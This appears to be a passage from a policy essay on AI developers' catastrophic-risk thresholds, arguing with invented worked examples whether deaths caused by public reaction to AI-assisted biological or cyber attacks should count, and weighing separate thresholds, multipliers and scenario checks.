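These scales help planners compare a flood with a terrorist attack that may kill fewer people but disrupt the country more. They are less useful for AI thresholds. People can be terrified without doing anything dangerous, so a high score for fear can't be converted into a number of deaths. An AI developer also has to estimate how much worse its model would make an event, while a government only has to estimate how bad the whole event would be.

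### One expected death a year

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that directly kills 1,000 people. With a hostile operation run by hand, the amplification factor is 1.2, so the attack kills 1,200 people in total. With AI the factor is 1.3, and the total is 1,300. The expected number of deaths a year rises from 12 to 13, and AI's increment is:

0.01 × 1,000 × (1.3 − 1.2) = 1 death a year

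In most years nobody dies, but in about one year in a hundred AI adds 100 deaths. These figures are all invented, and the result is no more reliable than the least reliable of them. If AI actually raised the factor from 1.2 to 1.22, it would add an average of one death every five years.

Now suppose that an attack directly kills 800 people and that a rule applies to events with more than 1,000 deaths. The total is 960 at a factor of 1.2, without AI, and 1,040 at a factor of 1.3, with AI, so the 80 deaths AI adds bring the event within the rule. But AI makes this difference only if the attack directly kills between about 770 and 833 people. An attack that directly kills 700 would stay outside the rule even though AI added 70 deaths, and one that directly kills more than 833 would fall within it even without AI.

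Whether AI crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on luck and partly on whether the rule counts all deaths or only those that AI adds. The total of 1,040 is enough to cross it, but the 80 that AI adds are far too few. Most of the rules above are unclear about which they count, although Google DeepMind specifies that it means additional harm.

The example also assumes that AI doesn't make the attack itself more likely. Suppose that it can also help people to make the weapon, which raises the yearly chance from 1% to 1.5%:

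| What AI helps with | Yearly chance of attack | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1% | 1,200 | 12 | – |
| The messages only | 1% | 1,300 | 13 | 1 |
| The weapon only | 1.5% | 1,200 | 18 | 6 |
| Both | 1.5% | 1,300 | 19.5 | 7.5 |

If one team at the company assesses weapons and another assesses manipulation, they will report that AI adds 6 and 1 deaths a year, for a total of 7, when it really adds 7.5. If the weapons team also counts only direct deaths, it will report 5, and the total will fall to 6. In this example, ignoring ordinary public reaction accounts for 1 of the 1.5 missing deaths, and assessing the two risks separately accounts for the other 0.5.

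### Why count these deaths?

The simplest argument for counting deaths caused by public reaction is that they are as bad as deaths caused directly. There is no good reason for a rule meant to prevent mass casualties to count someone killed by inhaling a nerve agent but ignore someone who dies waiting for an ambulance delayed by a false alarm. Excluding reaction deaths would also lead to strange results. If a patient dies of anthrax after refusing antibiotics, an assessor counting only direct harm would have to work out whether the drugs would have saved her before deciding whether to count her death.

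The other main argument concerns the gap between the two teams. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI risk emerges from interactions and isn't confined to any single domain. It treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and counts systemic disruption and loss of trust among the consequences. In the table above, AI's help with the weapon increases the threat, and its help with the messages increases the consequences. When factors multiply, assessing each one with the others held fixed will understate their combined effect.

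The missing half a death in the example is small, though, and would stay small if AI had only a modest effect on either factor. The argument is stronger where a small change can cause a lot of harm, as with a disease that can only just keep spreading.

### Objections

One objection is that assessors would count the same deaths twice. If the attack kills 1,300 people, 300 of them through public reaction, the weapons team might report 1,300 deaths and the manipulation team 300, for a total of 1,600. The company can easily avoid this by counting deaths by event before assessing what AI contributed to each.

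The objection that nobody can measure how much AI adds to the harm is much harder to answer. Companies' judgements about biological weapons are uncertain too, but they can at least test whether novices complete more laboratory steps with a model than without one. No comparable test exists for how the public behaves after an attack. The laboratory experiments on AI persuasion don't fill this gap, because their participants were in no danger.

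People who favor counting the harm from public reaction can reply that leaving it out treats it as zero, which is also a guess. This is a good reason to count the harm that public reaction causes without AI, because disasters and hoaxes give us some idea of its size. It is a weaker reason to count the harm that AI adds, which may be close to zero in many cases.

Developers use risk thresholds to decide which safeguards to put in place before anything has happened, so a threshold can count harm from public reaction without anyone being at fault. Critics can also object that a developer shouldn't answer for harm with so many other causes, such as a mayor ordering a dangerous evacuation or a hospital having no spare beds. This is often a fair point about blame, but biological attacks also have many causes, including the attacker, and developers still take precautions against helping with them.

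The objection about free speech worries me more than the others. If a company had to keep harm from public reaction below some figure, the easiest way might be to stop its chatbot from discussing anything frightening. But true information can also cause harmful reactions, as it did at American petrol stations in 2021. A chatbot that refused to discuss an antidote's side effects in an emergency could hurt people who had a medical reason to ask, and might convince others that somebody was hiding something.

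Companies could reduce this risk by basing safeguards on what users do instead of which subjects they raise. They could look for accounts that impersonate officials or produce hundreds of contradictory eyewitness reports, and still answer ordinary questions. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release would suit this approach. But monitoring requires examining private conversations, and a false alarm could cut off a journalist or relief worker during a disaster.

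### A threshold, a multiplier or a scenario check?

A company that decides to count reaction harm could keep a separate threshold for manipulation, as Google DeepMind does. This gives someone at the company the job of studying manipulation, and it makes sense for harms that manipulation can do without an attack, such as large-scale fraud. But it is a poor way to catch paired attacks, because a model that adds 100 deaths to a rare attack would seem unimportant next to one that helps make the weapon. A test of persuasion in conversation would also miss forged pictures and hijacked alerts.

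No single multiplier for public reaction is defensible, though it would be simpler for the company to multiply the deaths in each biological or cyber scenario by, say, 1.3. The massacres after the 1923 Tokyo earthquake multiplied deaths by about 1.06 at most, while public reaction multiplied them by perhaps 1.5 after September 11 and nearly 9 in Hurricane Rita. A multiplier also fails for the many cyberattacks that directly kill nobody. Using one for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the company would have counted no deaths from public reaction even if drivers had died in fires while hoarding petrol.

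*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against reducing different paths to catastrophe to one universal equation, and argues that each step on a path needs its own evidence. The paper is about human extinction, but the warning also applies to harm from public reaction. Evidence that people flee from a gas attack doesn't show that a rumour would make more of them flee, or that AI would make the rumour more effective.

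The remaining option is a scenario check. For each serious biological or cyber scenario, assessors would estimate what the public would probably do without any hostile message, what a human-run operation could add, and what AI could add to that. They would give a range for each estimate and consider more than one kind of city. However, a company could complete the check and carry on as before. The GovAI post criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and contrasts this with Anthropic's commitment to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. A scenario check would also need outside reviewers, and the company would have to publish at least the ranges.

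Even rough ranges can be informative. Suppose assessors think that, in the earlier example of an attack with 800 direct deaths, ordinary public reaction would add 40 to 160 deaths, a human-run operation 0 to 80, and AI's contribution to the messages another 0 to 80. The total would be between 840 and 1,120. Without AI's contribution, it would be between 840 and 1,040, which could still exceed 1,000. A company would then have good reason to treat the scenario as one that could kill more than 1,000 people, and to spend most of its effort on preventing its model from helping with the weapon.
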